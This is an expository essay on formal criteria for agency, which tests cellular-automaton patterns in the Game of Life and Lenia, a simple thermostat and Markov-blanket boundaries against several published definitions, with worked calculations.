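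Whether a glider meets the condition of interactional asymmetry depends on how strictly we read that condition. In an empty grid, the glider's state determines where it goes, and so which squares it will meet next. This fits the equation for modulation, in which a system's state changes the terms of its interaction with its surroundings. But the glider heads in the same direction whether the squares in front of it are empty or contain something that will destroy it. It therefore doesn't meet the fuller definition of agency, which requires its motion to specifically help keep it going.

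The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of the three who proposed the conditions, had already raised a related objection. Self-production alone gives a system only two outcomes, survival and disintegration. Di Paolo argues that things can be better or worse for a system while it survives only if the system also regulates itself with respect to the limits of its survival, which he calls adaptivity.

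Beer replies that the glider's organisation determines both whether it survives a disturbance and what state a survivable disturbance leaves it in, which affects what it can survive next. A glider in the wedge form can survive more than three times as many surroundings as one in the rocket form. Beer suggests that these differences amount to different valuations of the glider's situation, and that a system's ordinary dynamics can produce adaptivity without a separate mechanism for it.

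He is right that adaptivity needs no separate mechanism, since the simulated cell that fled a poison had none. But the cell's response tended to take it out of danger, and the glider shows no such tendency across Beer's classes of disturbance. One class keeps the glider a wedge when it would otherwise have become a rocket, which leaves it sturdier, while another keeps it a rocket, which leaves it more fragile. The disturbances affect the glider's prospects, but a worsening of those prospects isn't what makes it change course.

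The 2024 paper helps to explain why. Whether a glider will survive beyond the next step depends partly on the second ring of squares around it, which has no effect on the glider until it changes the first ring. Beer and colleagues counted the arrangements of a glider and both rings. The glider will last another step in about 183 trillion of them and is about to break up in about 144 quadrillion. As a cell runs out of food, its catalyst level falls, which can alter its behaviour before it dies. Nothing in the glider runs down in this way, so it has no warning to act on. By Di Paolo's standard, the glider persists but has no norm of its own.

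### Lenia

The Game of Life may be too coarse for anything better. Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019, is a family of cellular automata in which a square can take any value from 0 to 1. Its moving patterns are smooth blobs that look rather like microorganisms. Beer and colleagues say it is not yet clear how to apply their method to Lenia, because a continuous pattern has no separate processes to list and link. Researchers have had to test Lenia patterns from the outside instead.

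Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, did this on a large scale. Their work first appeared as a preprint, and Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version, under the same title, in *Science Advances*. The preprint gives the update rule in full. In a slightly simplified notation, it is

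A(t+1) = clip[ A(t) + (1/T) Σₖ hₖ Gₖ(Kₖ ∗ A(t)) ]

Gₖ(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μₖ)² / 2σₖ²) − 1

where A(t) is the grid at time t. For each square, Kₖ adds up the values of the squares around it, with weights that depend on distance. This gives a single number u, which measures how crowded the neighbourhood is. The growth function Gₖ then turns u into a change in the square's value. If u equals μₖ, growth is at its maximum of 1. As u moves away from μₖ in either direction, growth falls and approaches −1, so a square shrinks when its neighbourhood is too sparse or too crowded, much as in the Game of Life. The number σₖ sets how quickly this happens, hₖ weights the different rules, T controls the size of each step, and "clip" keeps every value between 0 and 1.

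Hamon and colleagues combined ten such rules, which took 132 numbers to specify. The starting arrangement was a 40-by-40 square of values. They added a separate layer of obstacles, which wipe out any part of a pattern that grows into them. An obstacle has no effect at a distance, so it can influence a pattern only by deforming it on contact.

### How the guided search works

Most settings of these numbers produce patterns that vanish or spread across the grid. Hamon and colleagues therefore used what they call an intrinsically motivated goal exploration process, a search algorithm that generates its own series of targets. Each target is a position on the grid, and the algorithm searches for a rule and a starting arrangement that produce a compact blob there after 50 steps.

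The algorithm begins with 40 random settings and records where the pattern from each one ends up. It then picks a target, usually somewhat further from the start than any pattern has reached, and retrieves the stored setting whose pattern came closest. Next it runs Lenia from that setting and measures the difference between the final grid and a disk at the target. Since every operation in Lenia is differentiable or nearly so, the algorithm can trace this error back through all 50 steps and adjust the numbers to reduce it, the same method used to train neural networks. In four rounds out of five, it makes random changes to the setting before a shorter series of adjustments. Finally, it tests the new setting on 20 layouts of obstacles, stores the average position the pattern reached, and picks another target.

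A run has 120 such rounds. Early targets lie close to the start. Later ones lie in the right half of the grid, where eight obstacles appear in new random places each time, so the algorithm favours patterns that can hit obstacles and still reach the target. The targets exist only in the search algorithm, and nothing in the grid marks them when the pattern runs on its own after the search.

Hamon and colleagues then used their own tests to decide which results to call agents. A pattern had to last 2,000 steps, forty times longer than in the search, without vanishing or filling about a tenth of the grid. It had to stay in one piece, and its average mass over the last 500 steps had to be between half and twice its average over the first 500. A pattern counted as moving if its centre also got more than 100 squares from where it started within the first 1,000 steps.

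Hamon and colleagues then tested the moving patterns in 50 trials, each with 24 obstacles, one of them in the pattern's path. They call a moving pattern a "sensorimotor agent" if it survives more than 95% of the trials. A pattern survives a trial if it still passes the first set of tests at the end. A pattern that came to rest behind an obstacle could therefore pass, although Hamon and colleagues measured speed among obstacles separately.

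### What random search missed

They compared ten runs of the guided search with a random search that had the same budget of simulations.

| | Random search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 117,000 | about 117,000 |
| Moving patterns | 30 | 486 |
| Moving patterns that passed the obstacle test | 20 | 261 |

The guided search found 261 robust moving patterns, about thirteen times as many as random search. These are not all independent discoveries, because the algorithm builds new settings out of old ones. Even so, the comparison shows that a failed search can mislead. Random search found about one robust pattern in every 5,850 settings, so someone who had tried a thousand random settings would most likely have found none and might have concluded that Lenia does not contain any.

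The guided search could also have misled them. Two of its ten runs produced 183 of the 261 robust patterns, while another produced none, so an investigator who had made only that run would have found no robust patterns despite using a sophisticated algorithm and thousands of simulations. The choice of targets also mattered. When Hamon and colleagues drew targets evenly from the whole grid, the search found 110 moving patterns instead of 486, because much of the search went toward places that no pattern could yet reach.

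Researchers may also fail to recognise the abilities of patterns they have already found. Chan's original papers contain many moving patterns that he found by hand and with simple evolutionary algorithms. The best known, *Orbium*, dies when it hits an obstacle, and when Hamon and colleagues began, researchers did not yet know whether Lenia could support robust moving patterns. Yet the ten best patterns from Chan's collection survived 99% of trials with 24 stationary obstacles, a test nobody had given them before.

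The hand-found patterns, however, were slow and did badly under harder conditions. When the obstacles moved one square per step, the ten best patterns from the guided search survived 97% of trials, compared with 42% for those from random search and 2% for those found by hand. Patterns from the guided search also coped with disturbances that the search had not included. They survived every trial in which each square had only a one-in-five chance of updating at each step. Most survived even when Hamon and colleagues shrank them to 15% of their original scale.

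How rare agents are also depends on the criterion. About 1% of the random settings passed the first set of tests, but almost all of those patterns stayed in place. If persistence were enough for agency, random search would have found more than a thousand agents in the same sample. In the Game of Life, moving patterns can be found without a clever search. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer studied how gliders form and break up in grids with random starting arrangements.

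### Robust movement and goals

One objection is that a pattern can be very hard to destroy without pursuing any goal. A rubber ball bounces off walls and regains its shape, but it isn't trying to get anywhere. The obstacle test measures how often a pattern survives, and neither survival nor speed shows that the pattern is trying to bring about a particular state.

Hamon and colleagues say enough to suggest a reply to this objection, though they do not answer it directly. They claim only a primitive, sensorimotor form of agency, which requires a pattern to keep its integrity and react coherently to obstacles. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, they work in the enactive tradition, in which a system must constitute and maintain itself before it can have any further goals. They also describe their tests as proxies and concede that several of their analyses are "empirical estimations or subjective".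 For later work, they propose worlds in which patterns need food or energy, or some kind of memory, to survive.

Hamon and colleagues' best evidence that these patterns are more than just tough comes from an experiment in which they paused the simulation and deleted part of a moving pattern by hand. When the simulation resumed, the pattern changed direction and grew back. There was no obstacle to push it aside, so the deformation alone must have caused the turn. They conclude that sensing and deciding both happen through the pattern's shape.

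Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* offers a way to describe what sort of goal this might be. According to *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Flint defines an optimising system as one that moves toward a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. A Lenia pattern fits this definition if we take its own shape as the target. When Hamon and colleagues added heavy noise to the starting arrangement, the ten best patterns from the guided search still formed and survived in more than 90% of trials.

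*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* also considers retargetability, which is whether a small change would make the system aim at something else. The Lenia patterns do less well on this criterion. Hamon and colleagues got some patterns to follow a disk that an experimenter moved around the grid, but only after adding a new kind of element with its own rule. They found that rule by random search, choosing among the results by eye. By contrast, in the metabolic model of the bacterium, blocking the digestion of one food was enough to change where the cells gathered.

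The damaged pattern regains its shape, but this may be stability rather than regulation, as when a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern would come closer to having a norm of its own if turning after damage made it more likely to survive. Experimenters could test this by damaging many copies near an obstacle and checking whether those that turn survive more often than copies forced to go straight. If turning helps, and the pattern turns more often when turning would help, then, unlike the glider, it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings.

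In ordinary Lenia, mass can appear from nothing, so a pattern can repair itself without taking mass from anything else. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that conserves mass. A pattern there can grow only with mass that already exists, and several kinds of pattern can compete for it. This gives the patterns a resource whose loss could matter, though it doesn't give them a metabolism.

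### Action and perception inside a larger system

Hamon and colleagues hope that future work can apply more formal definitions of agency to systems like theirs. Biehl provides the beginnings of such a definition, with Beer's work on the glider as one of the main inspirations. Biehl regards Beer's work as a significant step, but it lacks a general definition of which patterns count as entities, and its account of perception works only in systems without randomness.

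Biehl starts by asking what makes a pattern a single thing over time. Methods that pick out interesting shapes at each moment have trouble when two gliders collide and one emerges, because they don't settle whether it is either of the originals. Biehl avoids the problem by evaluating a pattern across space and time together. Suppose that we divide a pattern x into parts x₁, x₂ and so on. Its integration with respect to that division is

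log [ p(x) / (p(x₁) p(x₂) …) ]

which is positive if the whole is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent. We then repeat this for every possible division and take the lowest value. If even the lowest value is positive, the pattern counts as an entity.

One of Biehl's simplest examples has two variables that never change and never influence each other. Each is equally likely to start at 0 or 1. The pattern "the first variable is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has a probability of ½. Each of its two parts also has a probability of ½, so the pattern would have a probability of ¼ if the parts were independent. Its integration is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1, so it is an entity. The pattern "both variables are 1 now" has a probability of ¼, the same as if its parts were independent, so its integration is 0 and it is not an entity. These results are correct because the system contains two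 separate lasting things rather than one.

The definition of action is meant to explain how a pattern can do something when the system's laws determine everything. Roughly, an entity acts at a given moment if a different entity could have been in its place, in exactly the same surroundings, and the next stage would then have been different. The surroundings alone therefore do not determine what happens next. To define perception, Biehl considers entities that are identical up to some moment and then continue differently. Two surroundings give the entity the same perception if each continuation is as likely in one as in the other. This generalises Beer's six classes, each of which groups surroundings that change a glider in the same way.

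These definitions are easy to satisfy. The same empty grid can surround a glider that is heading up and one that is heading down, so a glider plausibly acts at every step just by being one and not the other. This separates the pattern's contribution from that of its surroundings, but doesn't show whether the contribution does the pattern any good. Biehl leaves goals for later, arguing that we must be able to assign a series of actions and perceptions to one entity before we can ask what it is pursuing. Even this first stage is hard in practice. Biehl calculates entities, actions and perceptions for systems of two variables, whereas the grid that Hamon and colleagues used has 65,536 squares. Biehl says that the measure is not feasible for large systems without significant approximations.

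## A thermostat judged by four tests

Researchers had to search for robust patterns in Lenia before they could test any. A thermostat requires no search, and how it works is well known. The simplest kind, set to 20°C, closes a switch that turns on a heater when its sensor reads less than 20°C, and otherwise keeps the switch open. People can know exactly how this thermostat is built and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

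Writers have disagreed for decades about whether a thermostat is an agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, cite Russell and Norvig's textbook among the works that count even simple feedback systems as agents. They also cite the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, who hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent without being one. Four more recent proposals are each precise enough to apply to a thermostat.

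### Is a goal the better prediction?

Dennett distinguishes three stances an observer can take to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. In the design stance, the observer works from how its makers designed it to operate, and in the intentional stance, from what a rational agent with suitable beliefs and desires would do. An observer can take any of these stances toward anything, but they are not equally useful. For example, saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly.

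Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and consider two kinds of description. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_device is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the rules under consideration, and M_agent is the same average over goals. The averages can give some rules or goals more weight than others. The formula assumes that both kinds of description are equally likely at the start.

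Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device would choose each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules, while an agent would head for one of the balloons. The odds were hundreds of millions to one for a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 940 to one for an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions to walls would rarely have got it there.

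In one case from Orseau and colleagues, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Their calculation strongly favoured an agent if agents could change their goals along the way, but the same path looked more like a device if each agent had to keep one goal throughout.

They discuss the thermostat only informally, and treat it as a borderline case. The mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". In a more general version of the method, each description starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so a description ten bits shorter would start with an advantage of 1,024 to one. The thermostat's two descriptions are similar in length and make the same predictions, so the method favors neither. Other reactive systems can qualify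 more clearly as agents. One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it needs a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections in *Discovering Agents*. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, its rule is already so short that a goal cannot compress it further. This clearly applies to a two-position switch. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a lucky accident for agency. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any object could, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

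### Rewiring the heater

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Experimenters could then put the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Left would become the better choice, and a mouse that switched to it would have adapted its policy.

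A rule might change for reasons unrelated to its effects, so Kenton and colleagues add a check. The experimenters disconnect the choice from its consequences, for example by making the mouse end up in the same square whatever it chooses. If the mouse was adapting to get the cheese, its rule should no longer respond to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system. Two of the assumptions are that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can alter every relevant mechanism in a way the agents can learn about.

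The thermostat fails this test. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room instead of warming it, and point out that an existing thermostat would carry on as before. A device and an adapting agent would respond as follows in a cold room:

| | Fixed device | Agent that has learned what the switch does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal heater | On | On |
| Rewired heater | On | Off |

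To illustrate how much evidence this experiment could provide, suppose that each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.95 to the action it predicts and 0.05 to the other. Each time the rewired thermostat switches on in a cold room, the odds shift toward the device by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. Ten such readings favour the device by 19¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹² to 1. Before the rewiring, each reading shifts the odds by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so more readings would not change them.

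This number depends heavily on the assumed 0.95. If each hypothesis assigned a probability of only 0.6 to the action it predicts, ten readings would favour the device by about 58 to 1. The calculation also assumes the readings are independent, which would be false if the switch had jammed. The experimenter should therefore warm the room by other means and check that the thermostat still switches off.

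Someone could argue that the thermostat still wants a warm room and just doesn't know about the rewiring. The experiment cannot refute this, because an agent that never learns what its actions do would behave exactly like the fixed device. But anyone who argues this gives up the feature that Kenton and colleagues use to distinguish agents from lucky rocks.

Their verdict changes if the system includes the people who made the thermostat. If the designers had known that the heater cooled the room, they would have built the switch to work the other way, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. The training process adapts to what actions do, but the finished program generally does not. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls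 it "functional agency" because it concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

### Two futures and one switch

For Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, an unrefereed manuscript, agency is a matter of making a difference. A system has it if at least two policies are feasible for it and they lead to measurably different futures in the outside world. Tsiokos measures this with a version of empowerment, the quantity that Guckelsberger and Salge suggested as a norm for artificial agents:

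Emp = max I(A; Y)

A is a sequence of actions, Y is the state of the outside world afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the sequences that the system has the resources to carry out.

Tsiokos includes two checks against false positives. In the first, the system has only one possible action, so its empowerment is 0 bits however much it moves. In the second, a clock outside the system determines what happens next. A modeller who mistakes the clock's signal for the system's action will calculate 1 bit of empowerment instead of the correct 0.

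Tsiokos gives no verdict on the thermostat, so we must derive one. Suppose closing the switch reliably makes the room warmer after five minutes than leaving it open. If both positions count as available actions, the thermostat has 1 bit of empowerment and passes. But its rule permits only one position at any given temperature, and the temperature is part of its surroundings. If only the permitted position counts as available, the thermostat has one action and 0 bits of empowerment. Treating the switch position as a choice would then be much like treating the clock's signal as an action.

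The definition fits the more generous reading better, because Tsiokos calculates empowerment from the actions open to a system and not from the policy it follows. On that reading, the thermostat still has 1 bit after the heater is rewired. Closing the switch now makes the room colder, but the two outcomes are still easy to tell apart. Empowerment measures how much the switch could affect the room, even if the thermostat uses it in a way that defeats its purpose.

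Tsiokos thinks an agent needs more than influence. It must also be able to stay within a set of safe states and hold together as a stable object, which may require repairs. In one simulation, the system's large-scale states all failed a test of stability when the system could not repair hidden damage, and all passed when it could. A thermostat repairs nothing, but the modeller decides which states are safe. If "safe" means the room stays near 20°C, a thermostat with a working heater may qualify.

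### A rule that changes with experience

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distrust tests of outward behaviour, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems into three classes according to how an input I becomes a response R:

Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + noise

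Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise

Class III: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + noise, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t))

A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input, by an amount α that does not depend on the input. A Class II system can transform its input more thoroughly and can remember past inputs, but the rule T for doing so stays the same. In a Class III system, the rule changes according to the system's earlier responses. Kagan and colleagues propose that every agent belongs to Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent.

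They put the thermostat in Class I, even if its threshold can change. But they also list "bang-bang" thermostats, whose heaters are either fully on or fully off, under Class II. Their definitions support putting the simple thermostat in Class II. In Class I, we can work out the input from the output if we ignore noise, but we can't work out from a closed switch whether the room is at 19°C or 5°C. The thermostat they simulate avoids this problem because a timer controls its switching rather than the temperature, which makes it a poor model of a thermostat. The mistake doesn't affect the verdict, since neither class meets their condition for agency.

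Kagan and colleagues' example of Class III is also very simple. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has previously received. They simulated an ordinary memristor and one that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity, and gave each an input that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant level, as expected under a fixed rule, while the adaptive memristor's sensitivity rose. A single component can therefore meet the condition that the thermostat fails, so the condition is far from sufficient.

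Changing with experience is also different from adapting to the effects of one's actions. Imagine a thermostat that records how quickly the room warmed yesterday and uses this to decide when to start heating today. Its rule changes with experience, so it plausibly belongs to Class III. But if we rewire its heater to cool the room, it may just turn the heater on earlier each day and make the room colder. A thermostat with a sensor that detects the wiring, and a fixed rule for each case, would correctly reverse its behaviour after the rewiring without learning anything. Kagan and colleagues would not count it as Class III. For Kenton and colleagues, whether it is an agent depends on whether the modeller treats the wiring as one of its inputs or as part of how its actions affect the room.

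The four tests give these results for the simple thermostat:

| Test | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: does a goal predict its behaviour better than a fixed rule? | Undecided | The descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour |
| Kenton and colleagues: would its policy change if its actions had different effects? | No | The verdict is yes if the system includes the thermostat's designers |
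| Tsiokos: are there two feasible policies that lead to different futures? | Yes, on the more natural reading (derived) | The verdict is no if its rule limits which actions are feasible |
| Kagan and colleagues: does its rule change with experience? | No | The rule is fixed, whichever of the lower classes it belongs to |

### A goal for every system

The undecided verdict raises the question of which systems an observer can describe in terms of goals. McGregor and colleagues study this as part of what they call "as-if" agency, in which a system behaves as though it were an agent. They take no position on whether true agency requires something more.

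In their framework, to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals is to specify an imaginary environment with a success signal. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings, and it may be nothing like the real surroundings. The goal is for the success signal to occur at least once. An observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other behaviour would give it a better chance of success in the imaginary environment.

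Every system has at least one such description. Some are trivial, since any behaviour is optimal if success doesn't depend on behaviour. A deterministic system such as the thermostat also has a more specific one, which places it in an imaginary environment where it can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. The thermostat then "believes" that it must close its switch below 20°C and open it otherwise, or fail forever. Rewiring the heater does not refute this description, because the thermostat still does what the imaginary environment requires. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, proves that a system has a description under which its behaviour is the only optimal one if and only if the system is deterministic.

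A stricter standard might exclude some systems. In 2021 work that McGregor and colleagues summarise, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor interpret a system's internal states as beliefs and require the interpretation to stay consistent over time. When new information arrives, the system's next state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the previous one. Biehl and Virgo later extended this approach to goals. But the conditions for a consistent interpretation are fairly weak, and a system that has one such interpretation also has others.

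The 2024 framework has its own consistency rule, which unexpectedly requires the system to update its beliefs as though it has not yet succeeded. Suppose a system has already succeeded with probability 0.9 but cannot tell. If it has, action A would bring a second success, and if it hasn't, action B would bring the first. Only the first success counts, so the system should choose B. Whenever a description fits a system at one step, a version updated in this way fits it at the next, so requiring consistency does not rule out the trivial descriptions either. Limits on a system's memory can break this rule.

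McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues. If every behaviour is optimal for some goal, no particular kind of behaviour distinguishes agents. Orseau and colleagues have a good reply. Their method compares how well goals and rules predict behaviour, and can penalise long descriptions, so it does not depend on whether a goal description exists. The goal "do exactly what this rule says" has to include the whole rule, so it is no shorter than the rule itself. McGregor and colleagues accept that such descriptions will rarely be useful, and say that their framework cannot yet identify the better ones. An observer who wants to say that a system *really* has a goal therefore needs another principle for choosing among descriptions.

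### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every part of agency requires a choice like this. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. An observer must make a commitment about each condition before applying it. Abel and colleagues call these four commitments a reference frame and claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

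The thermostat illustrates all four. The verdict of Kenton and colleagues reverses depending on whether an observer draws the boundary around the device alone or includes the people who designed it. The source of an action depends on which variables are in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model omits a decision but includes the things it directly affects, their procedure will label those things as decisions. A model that left out the designers but allowed the design to change whenever the heater changed could therefore make the switch look like a decision-maker.

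Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C. We can still say that this is its goal, just as we can say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. A reward of zero for every outcome is also consistent with any behaviour, so we can never identify a unique goal from behaviour alone. A working thermostat responds differently to warm and cold rooms, so it adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if its rule must change, as Kagan and colleagues require.

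Abel and colleagues say their argument is philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They make a strong case that an observer has to make these choices, but a weaker one that the choices are arbitrary. Their examples treat a system as something that turns inputs into outputs, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues also look at its internal organisation. A bacterium's metabolism builds its membrane whether or not anyone draws a boundary there. Abel and colleagues could reply that counting only self-made boundaries is itself a commitment, but that commitment is about what agency requires, not about how to look at a particular bacterium. If frames include commitments of that kind, much of their claim reduces to the familiar point that a verdict on agency depends on the definition.

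Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But a property can depend on the frame and still be objective. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and neither fact is a matter of opinion. The comparison is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting measurements between frames, and Abel and colleagues have not yet provided any for agency. For now, two observers who use different frames may both be right about the thermostat, but neither can derive the other's verdict from their own.

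### Demonstrating an absence within a frame

If agency is relative to a description, it may seem that nobody could demonstrate its absence, because someone could always switch to a description under which the system is an agent. The best reply is to include the frame in the claim. Instead of saying that no system within the constraints C is an agent, an investigator says that none is an agent under frame F:

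∀x (C(x) → ¬A_F(x))

This claim is true or false even for people who prefer a different frame. F might draw the boundary around the thermostat and require its policy to respond to the effects of its actions. If the heater is then rewired and the thermostat doesn't reverse its response over ten readings, people on both sides have evidence that it fails F's requirement.

We can also test for adaptation with the system's boundary drawn around the switch, around the switch and its sensor, or around the whole device including the heater. In the last case, rewiring the heater would alter the system itself, so the experimenter should change something outside it, for example by redirecting the warm air outdoors in a way that draws cold air into the room. The thermostat would carry on as before in all three cases, so it fails to adapt. The result changes only when the system includes someone who might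 redesign or repair the thermostat.

No experiment can extend this to every possible description, because McGregor and colleagues have shown that some goal always fits. But an observer who accepts any description cannot claim to have discovered agency either, because by that standard stones and broken thermostats have it too. To make a claim that could be wrong, both sides have to say in advance which descriptions they will accept, and why. Someone who predicts that the thermostat will keep the room at 20°C has made such a claim, and the rewired heater can refute it. If they then say that the thermostat's goal was only to close the switch in a cold room, they have replaced the claim with one that the experiment did not test.

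## Coupled random variables and the boundary of an agent

Observers who draw a thermostat's boundary in different places can reach different verdicts on its agency. A statistical criterion might settle where the boundary lies without relying on anyone's choice, and the best-known candidate is the Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that makes what lies inside it and what lies outside it statistically independent once we know the values of the blanket itself. If e stands for the external variables, b for the blanket and i for the internal variables, the condition is

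p(e, i | b) = p(e | b) p(i | b)

Someone who knows b then learns nothing more about i by looking at e. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea for networks of variables in which influence never runs in a circle. In such a network, we can find a variable's blanket from the connections alone. The blanket consists of the variables that act directly on that variable, the variables it acts on directly, and any others that act directly on this second group.

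The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a larger role in his free energy principle, which he developed at length in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). He divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the surroundings. A cell's membrane is the usual example. The principle's main claim is that we can read the internal states of any system with such a blanket as inferring what is going on outside. They supposedly encode a guess q about the external states and change so as to lower the variational free energy:

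F = −log p(b) + D[ q(e) ‖ p(e | b) ]

The first term is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. The second is never negative and measures how far the guess is from the actual probabilities of the external states given the blanket. Lowering F by changing q therefore brings the guess closer to the correct Bayesian answer. If the claim holds, a very simple system could have something like perception and belief just by having the right kind of boundary.

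### Three variables in a row

The smallest system in which we can test for a blanket has one external variable e, one boundary variable b and one internal variable i. Let them change according to

dx = −Ax dt + √2 dW

where x = (e, b, i), dW adds independent random noise to each variable, and the matrix A sets how strongly the variables react to themselves and to each other. In the long run they have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose covariance matrix Σ satisfies AΣ + ΣAᵀ = 2I. For Gaussian variables, b is a Markov blanket exactly when the following quantity is zero:

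cov(e, i | b) = cov(e, i) − cov(e, b) cov(b, i) / var(b)

Suppose first that neighbours influence each other equally, so that A = [[1, −0.5, 0], [−0.5, 1, −0.5], [0, −0.5, 1]]. Then suppose influence runs only one way, from e to b to i, so that A = [[1, 0, 0], [−1, 1, 0], [0, −1, 1]]. In both matrices the entries that link e and i are zero, so e and i do not act on each other directly.

| | Equal coupling | One-way coupling |
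|---|---|---|
| cov(e, i) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| cov(e, b) | 1 | 1/2 |
| cov(b, i) | 1 | 7/8 |
| var(b) | 2 | 3/2 |
| cov(e, i \| b) | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 | 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24 |

The variable b is a Markov blanket when the coupling is equal, but not when it is one-way, even though e then affects i only through b. This is because i responds to b with a delay, so it depends on b's earlier values as well as its present one. Suppose we know the present value of b and then learn that e is high. Since e pulls b upward, b was probably lower a moment ago than we would otherwise have thought. The internal variable i is still adjusting to that earlier value, so it is probably lower too.

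Once we know b, the correlation between e and i is only about −0.04, and an experimenter would need roughly 5,000 independent readings to detect it reliably. The effect shrinks quickly as the coupling weakens. If we replace the two couplings of strength 1 with couplings of strength c, the covariance becomes −c⁴/(16 + 8c²), which is about −0.000006 when c is 0.1. A weakly coupled system can therefore come very close to having a blanket without having one, so anyone who reports that a real system has a blanket should state how much remaining correlation they allow.

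### How narrow the conditions are

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often systems of this kind meet the principle's requirements. They chose linear systems with noise and weak coupling, which are about the simplest to which the principle could apply and have statistics that can be worked out with algebra. They divided the variables into external, sensory, active and internal states. External and sensory states could not respond directly to internal states, and active and internal states could not respond directly to external ones. They assumed this wiring and a steady state, and tested the remaining steps of the derivation.

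The first was the blanket. If we count only effects proportional to the strength of the couplings, the blanket always holds. At the next level of precision, external and internal states remain linked by an amount proportional to

C_es C_is + C_ea C_ia

where C_es is the effect of the sensory state on the external state, C_ia is the effect of the active state on the internal state, and so on. For most settings this sum is not zero. It vanishes if the terms happen to cancel, if influence runs in a single one-way loop, or if two layers of blanket states separate inside from outside. Even these arrangements generally lose their blanket under stronger coupling, unless the coupling is perfectly symmetric.

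The derivation also restricts how the system moves. Its average motion can be split into a part that heads toward more probable states and a part, called solenoidal, that circulates among equally probable ones. Solenoidal motion is absent at thermodynamic equilibrium, and living things are far from equilibrium. The derivation requires that this motion not link one group of states with another. Aguilera and colleagues found that, even under very weak coupling, this requirement is met only if external states have no direct exchange with active states, internal states have none with sensory states, and the groups that do interact influence each other equally in both directions.

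They think this excludes most living systems, which may need unequal exchanges to keep their inside different from their outside and to regulate the flow of matter and energy. Unequal coupling alone does not amount to the modulation that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent. Still, it is awkward for a theory of organisms if its boundary is easiest to find where the two sides affect each other equally.

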